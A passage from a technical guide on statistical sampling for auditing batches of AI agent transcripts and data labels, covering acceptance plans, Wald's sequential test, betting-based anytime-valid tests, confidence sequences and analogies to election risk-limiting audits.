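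ISO's *Sampling procedures for inspection by attributes* (2020), the second part of the standard, uses a "limiting quality" instead of an AQL for isolated batches. This works like the LTPD, and the consumer's risk at that error rate is usually below 10 percent. An auditor with one batch of transcripts should use this part or calculate a plan directly, as in the table above. Direct calculation also allows a consumer's risk of 5 percent.

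These plans limit the error rate of the whole batch, including the sample, but Bernburg and Klauenberg (2025) show in *Plans for Acceptance Sampling by Attributes When Observations Are Destructive* that they don't limit the error rate of the items left after the sample is removed. This matters when testing uses up the items, as when inspectors germinate seeds. In their worst example, the standard prescribes 50 clean checks for a batch of 90 and a limit of 2 percent. Only 40 items remain, so a single faulty one means an error rate of 2.5 percent, which exceeds the limit. Under a uniform prior, the formula for unread transcripts in the previous section gives a 51/91 chance that all 40 are sound, and so a 44 percent chance that the remainder exceeds the limit.

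An auditor can calculate the limit on the error rate for the whole batch or only for the unchecked outputs, and the two differ little when the batch is large. If a random sample of 277 from 2,000 transcripts contains no faults, at most 19 of the other 1,723 are faulty at 95 percent confidence. That is 0.95 percent of the whole batch, or 1.1 percent of the unchecked transcripts. The whole batch is normally the right basis, because transcripts can still be used after they are checked. An auditor who sets the checked outputs aside, for instance to use checked labels as a test set, should calculate the limit for the rest.

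### Skipping batches and checking a stream

A producer with a good record can qualify for even lighter checking through skip-lot sampling, in which inspectors leave some batches unchecked after enough earlier ones have passed. Dodge introduced the method in 1955, according to *Skip-Lot Sampling* (1990). ISO added it to ISO 2859-1 in the 2026 edition, with requirements that the producer and the product must meet first. If a company skipped a batch of transcripts, it would have no direct evidence about that batch and would be relying on the agent and its tasks staying the same.

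Some agents deliver work as a stream that doesn't divide naturally into batches. *A Criterion to Limit Inspection Effort in Continuous Sampling Plans* (1958) describes CSP-1, a continuous plan that Dodge devised for production lines like this. The inspector checks every item until i in a row are free of defects, then checks only a fraction f of the items. When the inspector finds another defect, they go back to checking every item.

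If errors occur independently at a constant rate p, the long-run share of outputs checked is

F = f / (f + (1 − f) × (1 − p)^i),

and the average residual error rate after corrections is p × (1 − F). With i = 100 and f = 1/10, that average never exceeds about 1.1 percent. People read about 12 percent of the outputs if the agent's error rate is 0.2 percent, and 95 percent of them if it is 5 percent.

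Like the AOQL for batches, this limit is a long-run average, and it depends on the error rate staying constant. If an update raised the rate to 5 percent while the inspector was checking one output in ten, an average of about 200 outputs, containing about 10 errors, would go by before a check caught an error. The section "Errors that cluster, change over time or differ in severity" covers such changes.

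### Acceptance sampling for data labels

*On Efficient and Statistical Quality Estimation for Data Annotation* (Klie, Haladjian and colleagues, 2024) applies acceptance sampling to the labels that people attach to text for training and testing AI models. It reports that acceptance sampling can reduce the sample by up to 50 percent compared with the more familiar method, estimating the error rate to within a chosen margin, "while providing the same statistical guarantees".

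The comparison has two settings. In the strict setting, a plan must accept at least 99 percent of batches with 1 percent errors and at most 10 percent of batches with 3 percent errors, while the estimate must be within one percentage point. In the relaxed setting, a plan must accept at least 95 percent of batches with 2 percent errors and at most 20 percent of batches with 5 percent errors, while the estimate must be within two percentage points.

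They then ran each method 1,000 times on two datasets whose errors other researchers had counted. CoNLL-2003, a collection of sentences with names marked, has errors in 6.4 percent of its 3,380 sentences. IMDB, a collection of film reviews labelled as positive or negative, has errors in 2.0 percent of 24,799 reviews. The table shows the average number of items each method needed. The sequential plan checks items one at a time and never checks more items than the single plan. For the estimates, the table uses the smaller of two sample sizes, the one that assumes the error rate is at the acceptable level.

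| Dataset and setting | Estimate | Single plan | Sequential plan with a cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoNLL-2003, strict | 803 | 585 | 92 |
| CoNLL-2003, relaxed | 288 | 278 | 98 |
| IMDB, strict | 992 | 682 | 462 |
| IMDB, relaxed | 260 | 305 | 155 |

Most of the saving comes from checking one item at a time. In the relaxed setting, an ordinary (n, c) plan saved almost nothing on CoNLL-2003, and on IMDB it needed more checks than the estimate did. The sequential plan saved most on CoNLL-2003, whose error rate is so far above both limits that a few dozen checks were usually enough for a decision. It saved less on IMDB in the strict setting, where the error rate lies between the acceptable and rejectable levels and the verdicts were inconclusive.

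Estimates and acceptance plans also offer less similar guarantees than the paper's summary suggests. An estimate gives a range for the error rate, while a plan gives only a decision to accept or reject the batch. In the relaxed setting, a batch with 5 percent errors would have a one in five chance of passing. An auditor who needs only that decision can use a plan and check fewer items. Klie and colleagues simulated the checking with known errors, so the study doesn't show how well the plans work when human checkers miss some errors.

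Klie and colleagues used whole sentences as the sampling unit for CoNLL-2003 because one sentence can contain several names, and a mistake about one often causes a mistake about the next. They counted a sentence as wrong if any label in it was wrong. Under the same rule, a transcript with five faults counts as one wrong output.

### What can count as a batch

A factory batch should come from one process under stable conditions. Dodge and Romig advised against combining goods made from different materials or by different methods. *MIL-R-48233A(MI)*, a US military specification, requires one manufacturer, one unchanged process and the same revision of the drawings.

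For AI outputs, the equivalent batch comes from one model version, with one prompt and one set of tools, doing one kind of task over a limited period. Like a revised drawing, a new system prompt should start a new batch. tianpan.co suggests treating a week of dependency updates from one workflow as a batch, and warns that mixing workflows "destroys the statistics".

That warning is too strong for a fixed batch, because a random sample puts an upper bound on the error rate of the whole batch, however mixed it is. But the error rate in one part can be much higher. Suppose the company switched to a new model for the last 200 of the 2,000 transcripts. If all 277 sampled transcripts are clean, up to 19 faulty ones could remain at 95 percent confidence, and all 19 could come from the new model. The new model's error rate would then be 9.5 percent, even though the batch passed at 1 percent. Mixing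 is a bigger problem for switching rules, skip-lot sampling and continuous plans, because these use the results of past checks to decide how much to check next.

The auditor could treat each model version as a separate batch, but this would require more readings in total. If the 2,000 transcripts came from four versions with 500 transcripts each, showing that every version's error rate is below 1 percent would take 225 clean readings per version, or 900 in all, instead of 277 for a single batch. As a compromise, the auditor could keep one batch and sample from each version in proportion to its size. The Department of Defense recommends this kind of sampling where a batch has identifiable parts. It guarantees that every version is sampled, but with about 69 readings from each, a version with no errors in its sample could still have an error rate of about 4 percent.

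## Sequential tests with boundaries fixed in advance

Used alone, each of the previous section's four plans, from 277 readings with no errors allowed to 686 with three, has a 5 percent chance of passing a batch of 2,000 transcripts that contains 20 faulty ones. An auditor who works through the plans in order, extending the sample to the next plan's size whenever there is one error too many, has an 11 percent chance of passing that batch. The first look contributes 5.0 percentage points, and the later ones add 2.7, 2.0 and 1.6. As with repeated fresh samples, an auditor who could keep extending the sample forever would eventually pass work with an error rate exactly at the tolerance.

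Spencer and Kevan de Lopez (2017), in *Item-by-item sampling for promotional purposes*, give a Bayesian list of stopping points for companies that want to advertise their accuracy. With 300 records and a uniform prior, a company that finds no errors in 50 checks, one in 77 or two in 101 may claim a 95 percent probability that fewer than 5 percent of the records are wrong. If 16 of the 300 are wrong, just over 5 percent, a company that follows the list to 101 checks has a 9.9 percent chance of making the false claim. Spencer and Kevan de Lopez put this risk below 10 percent for a version that stops at 103 checks, and accept it because a wrong claim would do little harm. An auditor deciding whether to ship code may need a lower risk.

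Like double sampling, a sequential test avoids the problem by fixing every stopping point in advance, but the auditor decides after each reading whether to stop.

### What auditing standards say about extending a sample

Under the FRC's *ISA (UK and Ireland) 530* (2009), the British regulator's edition of the international standard on audit sampling, an auditor whose sample gives no reasonable basis for a conclusion about whether a company follows its own procedures "might extend the sample size", test a different procedure or change other parts of the audit. The standard gives no method for calculating the risk after an extension.

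The PCAOB standard has no rule for extending a sample either. Its example, with a tolerance of 5 percent, treats no errors in 60 items as acceptable and two or more as too many, but does not cover exactly one. Under the standard, if the sample does not support the auditor's plan, the auditor should reconsider the other audit work.

The *Financial Audit Manual* (2026), which the US Government Accountability Office (GAO) and federal inspectors general issue jointly, is stricter. It says that expanding this kind of sample is "generally not appropriate" unless the auditor planned it in advance, and that the auditor should consult a sampling specialist first. The auditor also may not use the manual's table to evaluate an extended sample. The table allows no errors in 45 items, one in 78, two in 105, three in 132 and four in 158. Each row, used alone, gives 90 percent confidence at a tolerance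 of 5 percent, but an auditor who worked down all five rows would pass a large population with 5 percent errors about 22 percent of the time instead of 10 percent.

The auditor has to set the plan before sampling because the risk depends on what the auditor would have done if the results had been different. An audit that stops after 277 clean transcripts looks like a fixed sample of 277, but if the auditor would have extended it after an error, the true risk was above 5 percent. Nobody can calculate that risk unless the auditor decided beforehand how to respond to each possible result.

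### Wald's sequential probability ratio test

The statistician Abraham Wald published the standard method in 1945. The auditor chooses a good error rate p₀ and a bad one p₁, then checks outputs one at a time. After n checks with k errors, the auditor calculates how many times likelier the results are at the bad rate than at the good one:

Λ = (p₁/p₀)^k × ((1 − p₁)/(1 − p₀))^(n − k).

This ratio starts at 1. The batch fails when Λ rises to an upper threshold A and passes when it falls to a lower threshold B.

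The thresholds follow from the risks the auditor will accept. Let α be the risk of failing a batch at the good rate (the producer's risk) and β the risk of passing one at the bad rate (the consumer's risk). Every sequence of results that ends in a pass is at most B times as likely at the bad rate as at the good rate. Adding up all those sequences gives β ≤ B × (1 − α). The same argument for sequences that end in a fail gives 1 − β ≥ A × α. Wald treated both as equalities, which gives

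A = (1 − β)/α and B = β/(1 − α).

Take a good rate of 1 percent, a bad rate of 5 percent and both risks at 5 percent. The thresholds are then 19 and 1/19. Each error multiplies Λ by 5, and each clean transcript multiplies it by 0.95/0.99, or about 0.96. A run of clean transcripts brings Λ down to 1/19 after

ln(19) / ln(0.99/0.95) = 71.4

readings, so 72 clean transcripts in a row end the audit in favour of the batch. Cancelling one error takes ln(5)/ln(0.99/0.95), or about 39, more clean transcripts. The batch therefore passes after 112 readings with one error, or 152 with two. It fails if the second error comes within the first 8 readings, the third within the first 48 or the fourth within the first 88, and so on in steps of 40.

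| True error rate | Chance of passing | Average number of readings |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 97% | 113 |
| 2.5% | 54% | 158 |
| 5% | 5% | 79 |

The smallest fixed plan that keeps both risks within 5 percent is (181, 4), so the sequential test saves more than a third of the reading at the good rate and more than half at the bad one. Wald and Jacob Wolfowitz later proved that no test with equally low risks has a smaller average sample at either rate. Their proof does not cover the rates in between, where the test is slowest because errors and clean readings nearly cancel out.

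### Overshoot and truncation

Wald's thresholds are approximate because Λ overshoots them instead of landing exactly on one. One error can carry Λ from just under 19 to almost 95, and the test doesn't use the excess evidence. Wald's formulas for the average sample size leave out overshoot, so they give 107 readings at the good rate and 64 at the bad rate, instead of 113 and 79. Overshoot also lowers the risk of failing a good batch to 2.9 percent. The risk of passing a bad batch stays at 5.0 percent because clean readings move Λ in small steps, which hardly overshoot.

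Other settings may be less lucky. Fischer and Ramdas (2025), in *Improving Wald's (approximate) sequential probability ratio test by avoiding overshoot*, point out that Wald's thresholds guarantee only that the two risks add up to no more than α + β, so one of them can exceed its limit. Thresholds of 1/α and β, here 20 and 1/20, keep each risk within its own limit. In this example the guarantee costs one more reading, 73 clean transcripts instead of 72, so there is little reason to go without it. (With these thresholds Λ works as an e-process, which "Tests that allow stopping at any time" explains.)

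Fischer and Ramdas also recover some of the wasted evidence by enlarging the steps of the ratio while capping it at the threshold. In simulations with normally distributed data and a test that could stop early in only one direction, this reduced the sample size by 3.4 to 11.8 percent. They found only a small gain for yes-or-no results from items drawn without replacement, as in an audit.

A second practical problem is that Wald's test has no maximum length. At a true error rate of 2.5 percent, about one audit in ten would need more than 312 readings. Auditors with a budget therefore usually truncate the test by capping the number of readings, as Klie and colleagues did with the capped plan for data labels. If the auditor fails every batch still undecided at the cap, the cap cannot raise the risk of passing a bad batch, but it makes more good batches fail. With a cap of 200 readings, a batch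 at the good rate passes 90 percent of the time instead of 97 percent. An auditor who wants to pass some of the undecided batches has to recalculate the risks with the cap included.

### A sequential test for the 2,000 transcripts

For the 2,000 transcripts, the bad rate must be the 1 percent tolerance, as in the acceptance plans. Suppose the auditor counts the batch as bad if 20 transcripts are faulty and good if 2 are.

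Spencer and Kevan de Lopez object that Wald's formula assumes an almost unlimited supply, while a sample may be a large part of a small batch. The auditor can deal with this by using the probabilities for drawing without replacement in the ratio:

Λ = [C(N − n, 20 − k) / C(N, 20)] / [C(N − n, 2 − k) / C(N, 2)].

With thresholds of 20 and 1/20, the batch passes after 306 readings with no errors, 509 with one or 733 with two. It fails if the second error comes within the first 235 readings, or if a third appears at any point, since a batch with only 2 faulty transcripts cannot yield three errors. No audit can therefore go past 733 readings.

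| Rule | 2 faulty: chance of passing | 2 faulty: average readings | 20 faulty: chance of passing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed plan (277, 0) | 74% | 277 | 5% |
| Fixed plan (431, 1) | 95% | 431 | 5% |
| Double sampling (300, then 204) | 95% | 352 | 5% |
| Sequential test | 99% | 368 | 5% |

The sequential test passes more good batches than double sampling but takes about five more hours of reading on average. It needs 306 clean readings instead of 277 because it reserves some of the 5 percent risk for batches that pass with one or two errors. It is also harder to schedule, since the audit could take 102 hours or 244.

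### Kato and Nakagawa's test for finite batches

Kato and Nakagawa use the observed share of errors instead of a likelihood ratio, and find the boundaries by simulation. Tze Leung Lai derived sequential tests for finite batches mathematically in 1979, but simulation is easier to adapt to different audit designs.

The auditor starts with a batch of known size and a tolerance, which accountants call the tolerable deviation rate. The tolerance sits within an indifference region, a range of error rates where either verdict is acceptable. In one numerical example, the batch has 100 items, the tolerance is 20 percent and the region runs from 15 to 25 percent. The test has at most a 5 percent chance of failing a batch with an error rate of 15 percent or less, and at most a 5 percent chance of passing one with an error rate above 25 percent.

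Next, a computer generates 10,000 random reading orders for a batch with exactly 15 percent errors and 10,000 for one with exactly 25 percent. These rates are called least favourable because, of all the rates outside the region between them, they make a wrong verdict most likely. Starting with the first reading, the computer sets the upper boundary as low as it can while letting no more than 5 percent of the simulated audits of the first batch cross it so far. It sets the lower boundary as high as it can under the same limit for audits of the second batch. It then drops the audits that have stopped and moves on to the next reading.

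In the real audit, people read items in random order until the share of errors crosses one of the boundaries. If it never does, they read the whole batch and know the error rate exactly. Strictly, the guarantee applies only to boundaries calculated from exact probabilities, and the simulated boundaries approximate these.

In the simulated batches of 100, the rate of wrong verdicts outside the indifference region stayed at roughly the 5 percent target, and audits took longest when the error rate was near the tolerance. Kato and Nakagawa then ran the test on three public datasets with known labels, using 1,000 random orders for each. One dataset shows whether government auditors had marked Indian firms as suspicious, and the other two show whether American companies' accounts for a given year were misstated.

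| Dataset | Records | Error rate | Indifference region | Average read | Median read | Wrong verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indian firms | 776 | 39.3% | 25–35% | 34 | 28 | 2.2% |
| US companies, 2014 | 5,627 | 0.07% | 0.8–1.2% | 429 | 391 | 0% |
| US companies, 2000 | 6,752 | 1.27% | 0.8–1.2% | 913 | 721 | 4.6% |

In these audits, the amount of reading depended more on how far the error rate was from the tolerance than on the size of the batch. The two American lists are similar in size, but the one with an error rate just outside the indifference region took about twice as much reading as the other, and a tenth of its audits required more than 1,889 records.

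Some of these figures do not fit the method as described. Under the written rule, about 240 clean records should be enough to pass the 2014 list. Since 84 percent of random orders begin with that many, the median audit should have stopped at about 240 records, but it took 391. The Indian result has the opposite problem. Wald's theory implies that a test needs more than 50 records on average if it fails a list with 39.3 percent errors 97.8 percent of the time and a list with 25 percent errors at most 5 percent of the time. The reported average is 34, so the code may be failing good lists more often than the stated 5 percent. An auditor using the method should calculate the boundaries independently and test them on simulated batches.

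The written rule also works poorly for rare errors, because it uses up the permitted risk as early as possible. For the 2,000 transcripts, with the region running from 2 to 20 faulty ones, letting the batch pass after 277 clean readings would use nearly all of the 5 percent. A batch with one error in those readings would then need roughly 850 readings to pass, compared with 509 under the likelihood-ratio test. An auditor can fix this by reserving part of the risk for later stopping points.

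The indifference region also affects what the auditor can claim. With a tolerance of 1 percent and a region that extends up to 1.2 percent, a batch with 1.1 percent errors can pass more than 5 percent of the time. To have 95 percent confidence at the tolerance, the auditor has to set the top of the region at the tolerance, as in the transcript example. Kato and Nakagawa also describe a one-sided version that directly limits the risk of passing any batch at or above the tolerance. It can stop early only to pass a batch, so the auditor will usually end up reading all of a bad one. This makes sense only if someone would have to check a rejected batch in full anyway.

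## Tests that allow stopping at any time

The sequential tests described so far require the auditor to fix every stopping point before reading any transcripts. Audits often depart from the plan because a deadline moves forward, a reviewer leaves, or a manager asks halfway through whether the results are good enough yet. An anytime-valid test keeps its guarantee however often the auditor looks at the results and whenever the auditor stops. This requires some extra reading. In the first example below, the auditor needs 73 clean transcripts instead of 59.

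### Betting against a bad batch

Suppose the tolerance is 5 percent and the supply of transcripts is very large. The auditor starts with notional wealth of 1 and, before reading each transcript, bets part of it that the transcript will be clean. The odds are fair for a batch with exactly 5 percent errors, where clean transcripts outnumber faulty ones by 19 to 1. A stake of 19 cents therefore wins 1 cent if the transcript is clean and is lost if it is faulty. If the auditor stakes a share s of their wealth, a clean transcript multiplies that wealth by 1 + s/19 and a faulty one by 1 − s.

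In a batch with 5 percent errors these bets are fair, because the average gain is 0.95 × s/19 − 0.05 × s = 0. The auditor loses money on average if the error rate is higher and makes money on average if it is lower. A large gain is therefore evidence that the error rate is below 5 percent.

Statisticians call the running wealth an e-process. It starts at 1, and if the hypothesis under test is true (here, that the error rate is 5 percent or more), its expected value is at most 1 at any stopping time. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (Zhou, Vossler and colleagues, 2026) uses e-processes to test AI systems, and the simplest one it describes is the likelihood ratio from Wald's test. A stake of 80 percent gives exactly the ratio comparing error rates of 1 and 5 percent, inverted so that it grows when the batch looks good. The wealth reaches 20 after 73 clean transcripts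 in a row, as many as Wald's test needed with a threshold of 1/20.

### Ville's inequality

The threshold of 20 comes from a result that the French mathematician Jean Ville published in 1939. If W is an e-process and the hypothesis under test is true, then

P(W ever reaches 1/α) ≤ α.

For a risk of 5 percent, 1/α is 20.

To see why, suppose 1,000 auditors each start with 1 and bet on the same bad batch. No bet favours them, so on average they hold no more than 1,000 in total, whatever stopping rule each one uses. Suppose each auditor stops on reaching 20. If more than 50 reached it on average, they alone would hold more than 1,000. So on average at most 50 of the 1,000 auditors, or 5 percent, ever reach 20.

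With a stake of 80 percent, the true risk is very close to this limit. The wealth can cross 20 only on a clean reading, which takes it to at most 20.84. The chance of ever passing a batch with exactly 5 percent errors is therefore between 1/20.84 and 1/20, or 4.8 to 5.0 percent, even if the auditor reads without limit. By contrast, Zhou and colleagues note that someone who recalculates an ordinary p-value after every observation is certain to reject a true hypothesis eventually.

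The auditor can also change the stake at any time, as long as they set it before reading the next transcript. Suppose the wealth is 5 and there is time for only 30 more readings. The auditor would need 34 clean readings to reach 20 at a stake of 80 percent, but only 28 if they staked everything from then on. If time runs out with the wealth at 8, the evidence falls short of the 5 percent standard, though it would have met a standard of one in eight, and the auditor can resume from 8 next week.

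The auditor may not abandon a losing run and start again with a fresh sum of 1, since that would add money the guarantee does not account for. The auditor must also still draw transcripts in random order. If the auditor uses earlier results to choose which transcripts to read, the test no longer measures the average error rate. The section "Using AI scores to decide what people check" covers what it can measure instead.

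### How much to stake

A larger stake shortens a run with no errors, but it increases the number of extra readings needed after each error. The table gives the total number of readings needed to pass at a tolerance of 5 percent.

| Stake | No errors | One error | Two errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 116 | 144 | 171 |
| 80% | 73 | 113 | 153 |
| 90% | 65 | 116 | 167 |
| 99% | 59 | 151 | 243 |
| 100% | 59 | never | never |

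An auditor who stakes everything is following the zero-error rule. The batch passes after 59 clean readings, and a single error before then leaves the auditor with nothing to stake. If the auditor stakes 99 percent instead, the batch still passes after 59 clean readings, because the number of readings is rounded up, and the auditor can recover from an error, though slowly.

The wealth grows fastest on average when the auditor stakes a fraction 1 − p/0.05 of it, where p is the true error rate. This rule, known as the Kelly criterion, gives a stake of 80 percent if the true rate is 1 percent and 100 percent if there are no errors. The auditor does not know p and has to guess it. A wrong guess never raises the 5 percent risk, but it can delay or prevent approval of a good batch. Too small a stake slows the audit, one that is far too large can shrink the wealth on average, and an auditor who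 stakes everything cannot recover from a single error.

Waudby-Smith, Stark and Ramdas (2021), in *RiLACS*, suggest a hedge for auditors with no good guess. The auditor divides the starting sum among several imaginary gamblers, who bet on the same readings with different stakes, and passes the batch when their combined wealth reaches 20. The combined wealth is still an e-process because a sum of fair bets cannot be favourable.

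### Betting on the 2,000 transcripts

In a fixed batch, each reading changes what is left, so the odds have to change too. Waudby-Smith and colleagues recalculate them before every draw. Suppose the auditor is betting against the claim that 20 of the 2,000 transcripts are faulty, and has found k errors in n readings. If the claim is true, the share of faulty transcripts among the unread ones is

m = (20 − k) / (2,000 − n).

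A clean transcript then multiplies the wealth by 1 + s × m/(1 − m), and an error multiplies it by 1 − s. After 200 clean transcripts, m has risen from 1 to 1.11 percent, so a clean transcript multiplies the wealth by a slightly larger factor than it did at the start. If more than 20 transcripts are faulty, the bets are worse than fair, so the guarantee still holds.

An auditor who stakes everything each time passes the batch after 277 clean readings, as under the zero-error rule. Another strategy sets the stakes using the likelihood ratio for 2 against 20 faulty transcripts, which the previous section used with thresholds of 20 and 1/20. The third strategy in the table splits the starting sum equally between these two.

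| Betting strategy | No errors | One error | Two errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stake everything | 277 | never | never |
| Likelihood ratio, 2 against 20 | 306 | 509 | 733 |
| Half on each | 290 | 565 | 781 |

With the likelihood ratio, a batch with 2 faulty transcripts always passes eventually, after 376 readings on average. The sequential test in the previous section had a lower average, 368, because it sometimes failed such a batch early. The betting version needs no failure boundary, and the auditor can give up or switch to reading everything at any point without raising the risk of a false pass.

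A third error still rules out a pass, so an auditor who expects more than two should put part of the starting sum on a ratio for 5 or 10 faulty transcripts.

### Confidence sequences

The same bets can produce a bound on the error rate. An ordinary 95 percent confidence interval is reliable only at a sample size chosen in advance. A confidence sequence is a series of intervals, one after each reading, and there is a 95 percent probability that all of them contain the true value.

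To build the interval, the auditor runs a separate bet against every possible error rate p, using the same readings but odds set for that p. After each reading, the interval contains all the rates whose bets have not yet reached a wealth of 20. By Ville's inequality, the bet against the true rate has at most a 5 percent chance of ever reaching 20, so the true rate stays in the interval throughout with at least 95 percent probability.

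For a large supply and a constant stake s, the upper end has a simple formula. After n readings with k errors, it is

U = (g − 1) / (g − 1 + s), where g = (20 / (1 − s)^k)^(1/(n − k)).

With s = 0.8, the upper bound on the error rate is 3.7 percent after 100 readings with no errors, compared with 3.0 percent for a single planned look. With one error in 100 readings, the bounds are 5.6 and 4.7 percent, respectively. For a fixed batch, the auditor makes the same calculation with odds that change at each draw, and a computer searches for the highest error rate not yet ruled out.

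Because all the intervals hold at once, the auditor can keep the lowest upper bound so far, even if a later error raises the current one. The bound also stays valid if the auditor chooses a tolerance after seeing it, although a tolerance chosen that way may not reflect what the company needs.

Some confidence sequences are far too wide for rare errors. Mohandas (2026), in *Chance-Constrained Inference for Hallucination Risk Control in Large Language Models*, uses one to decide whether a model answers a given question wrongly too often, with three possible verdicts: the risk is acceptable, it is too high, or the samples cannot settle it. The upper bound there is the observed error rate plus

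√(ln(2 × log₂(2n) / δ) / (2n)),

where δ is the permitted risk. This margin ignores how few errors there were, and an auditor would need about 1,220 clean readings to bring the bound below 5 percent, instead of 73. Nor does the formula as printed hold at every sample size. If the true rate is one half, random variation is certain to carry the estimate outside the margin eventually, though perhaps only after an enormous number of samples.

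### An experiment with repeated looks

People often watch AI leaderboards, which rank models by their average scores, while the tests are still running. To measure the effect of this repeated checking, *Rank Confidence Sequences* (Khosravi and Huo, 2026) simulated six models answering 2,000 questions and examined the ranking 200 times along the way. Each method was supposed to keep the chance of any false statement about the ranking to 5 percent. The table shows how often at least one look produced a false statement. McNemar's test and the z-test, both standard ways to compare two models on the same questions, are meant for a single look.

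| True abilities | McNemar's test | z-test | Anytime-valid test |
|---|---|---|---|
| All six models tied | 30% | 51% | 1.6% |
| Two tied pairs, at ranks 1 and 3 | 9.7% | 18% | 0.3% |
| No ties, gaps of 0.4 points | 4.6% | 11.7% | 0.2% |

The two standard tests were wrong in 3.3 and 3.6 percent of runs when all six models were tied and only one look was planned. The tests were therefore sound, and the extra looks caused the failures.

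A tie between models is like a batch whose error rate is exactly at the tolerance. Repeated looks raise the risk of a false verdict most in these cases, because a small fluctuation is enough to produce one. The increase was much smaller when the models differed even slightly, so an auditor who repeatedly checks a batch far above the tolerance runs less risk than the first row suggests, although the auditor does not know in advance how close the batch is to the tolerance.

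At 1.6 percent, the anytime-valid test was also more conservative than necessary. Khosravi and Huo acknowledge that standard methods can establish more at an early planned look, but their method can stop as soon as it reaches an answer. On recorded results for 395 real models, it needed 6.2 percent of the full evaluation to determine whether each one was in the top three on MMLU.

### Election audits

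Election officials use this kind of test in risk-limiting audits. They draw paper ballots at random and read them by hand until the evidence for the announced winner is strong enough. They are testing the hypothesis that the announced result is wrong. The risk limit, often written α, is the highest permitted chance of confirming a wrong result. If the evidence never becomes strong enough, the officials count every ballot, and the full count decides the election.

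Waudby-Smith and colleagues score each ballot 1 for the announced winner, 0 for the rival and ½ if it shows a valid vote for neither. The announced winner really won if the average score is above ½, so officials bet against the claim that it is ½ or less. They can stop sampling and count every ballot at any time, for any reason, because this cannot raise the chance that a wrong result stands.

If there are several rivals, the officials run one test for each and confirm the winner only when every test passes. They do not need to divide the risk limit among the tests, because they can confirm a wrong result only if the test against the real winner passes by mistake. The same reasoning applies to auditing AI outputs. Earlier, dividing the 5 percent risk among five kinds of error raised the sample from 299 clean checks to 459. If the batch passes only when all five kinds are shown to be below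 1 percent, 299 checks free of all five are enough. The auditor needs to divide the risk only when reporting a separate bound for each kind and claiming that all five bounds hold together.

The number of ballots that auditors need to read depends mostly on how close the election was. In a simulated audit of the Canadian district of Waterloo, where the winner had 31,085 of 63,708 votes in 2019, Waudby-Smith and colleagues confirmed the result after about 160 ballots. They drew the simulated ballots from the recorded totals, assuming those totals were correct.

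*Risk-Limiting Audits for Parliamentary Majorities* (Freestone, Leung and Vukcevic, 2026) reports simulated audits of India's 2014 election at a risk limit of 5 percent. The winning party needed 272 seats for a majority and won 282, in which about 282 million ballots were cast. Confirming all 282 seats took roughly 250 million ballots, while confirming only the majority typically took a few hundred thousand. The first figure is so high partly because the comparison method kept drawing ballots from every seat until it had settled the closest one. Even so, testing only the majority, which determined who could form the government, saved a great deal of work.

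Freestone and colleagues distinguish two kinds of election audit. Halving the winner's margin roughly quadruples the sample if officials only read the sampled ballots, but only doubles it if they can compare each paper ballot with the machine's record. Checking AI outputs is more like the second kind, because a person looks directly for the machine's mistakes. By the rule of three, halving the tolerance also doubles the number of checks.

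These audits are now routine in some American states. WSB-TV's *Georgia election 2026* (2026) reports that Georgia ran a record 20 of them after the November 2026 election, starting with state employees rolling 20 ten-sided dice. Officials counted more than a million ballots by hand, according to Focal News' *Georgia's Largest-Ever Risk-Limiting Audit Confirms 2026 Midterm Results With 99.98% Match* (2026). The percentage in that title measures how closely the two counts agreed, whereas the risk limit concerns whether the announced winners actually won.

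The dice produce a seed, a random number that determines which ballots to pull. Pennsylvania officials generated a 20-digit seed the same way in 2022 (Walker, 2026, *Here's how we know the election results will be accurate*). A company could do this for its transcripts by fixing the list of 2,000 first and then drawing the seed in front of witnesses, so that nobody could secretly redraw the sample until it showed no errors.

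An audit of AI outputs also resembles an election audit in that the collection is fixed, people can check items in random order, and they can fall back on reading everything in a batch of 2,000. That fallback would be impractical for a million transcripts, and the auditor would have to reject the batch or leave the question open.

Auditing transcripts differs from auditing elections mainly in that even a complete review would not give the true error rate. Waudby-Smith and colleagues assume a trustworthy paper record of the votes, so a full hand count would settle who won. A transcript may leave out the agent's reasoning, and a reviewer can read all of it and still miss an error. An election count also only has to be accurate enough to identify the winner, while an auditor of transcripts has to choose a tolerance. Election audits that sample whole boxes of ballots also have to allow for boxes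 of different sizes. "Errors that cluster, change over time or differ in severity" covers audits weighted by size.

### Stopping when an estimate is precise

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates AI models, takes a different approach in optstop, a software tool that decides when to stop running a model on test questions to save computing time. According to *Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026), testing can stop when the 97 percent credible interval, the Bayesian range for the model's score, is narrower than five percentage points or has almost stopped shrinking. If neither happens, the evaluation runs to its full planned length, according to AISI's *Optimal stopping*.

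Pilditch tried the tool in nine settings, each with about 2,000 planned trials of a model. It would have saved between 57 and 97 percent of the trials. On a scale from 0 to 1, the scores at the stopping point differed from the full-run scores by 0.006 on average and 0.022 at most.

The tool guarantees a narrow interval under the first condition but not under the second. Neither condition ensures that the interval contains the true score as often as its label suggests. In Pilditch's simulations of right-or-wrong scoring, intervals labelled 94 percent contained the true value only about 80 percent of the time, and never when the true success rate was exactly 0 or 1. Pilditch acknowledges that the guarantee concerns the interval's width.

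An interval narrow enough to stop sampling can also be too wide for an audit. Under a plain uniform prior, which is simpler than the model in optstop, 68 clean readings give a 97 percent interval from 0 to just under 5 percent errors. That meets the stopping target but does not show that the error rate is below 1 percent. When the measured success rate is below 1 percent, optstop's safeguard for rare events multiplies the interval's width by five before comparing it with the target. With that adjustment, the same calculation requires 348 clean readings.

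AISI designed the safeguard to catch dangerous abilities that a model shows only occasionally, so it works only when the success rate is low. If an auditor counts each clean transcript as a success, a good agent scores 99 percent and the safeguard never activates. To use it, the auditor has to count errors as the "successes".

Before relying on the tool, evaluators can run it in what AISI calls shadow mode, where the tool records when it would have stopped but the evaluation continues to the end. An auditor could test any stopping rule this way on an old batch that people have already read in full. An auditor who wants a precise estimate with reliable coverage could also still stop at a chosen width but use a two-sided confidence sequence, which keeps its 95 percent guarantee wherever the auditor stops.

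## Ranked searches that stop on the evidence of a random sample

Reading transcripts in random order is enough to decide whether a batch passes, but it finds few of the errors. If 40 of the 2,000 transcripts are faulty, a random sample of 277 contains five or six of them on average. A company that wants to repair the rest, or to trace every run in which the agent exposed a password, needs to reach the faulty transcripts sooner. Lawyers and medical researchers find relevant documents sooner by having a model rank them. But documents read in ranked order are not a random sample, so the auditor has to draw one separately to know when to stop.

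### How technology-assisted review works

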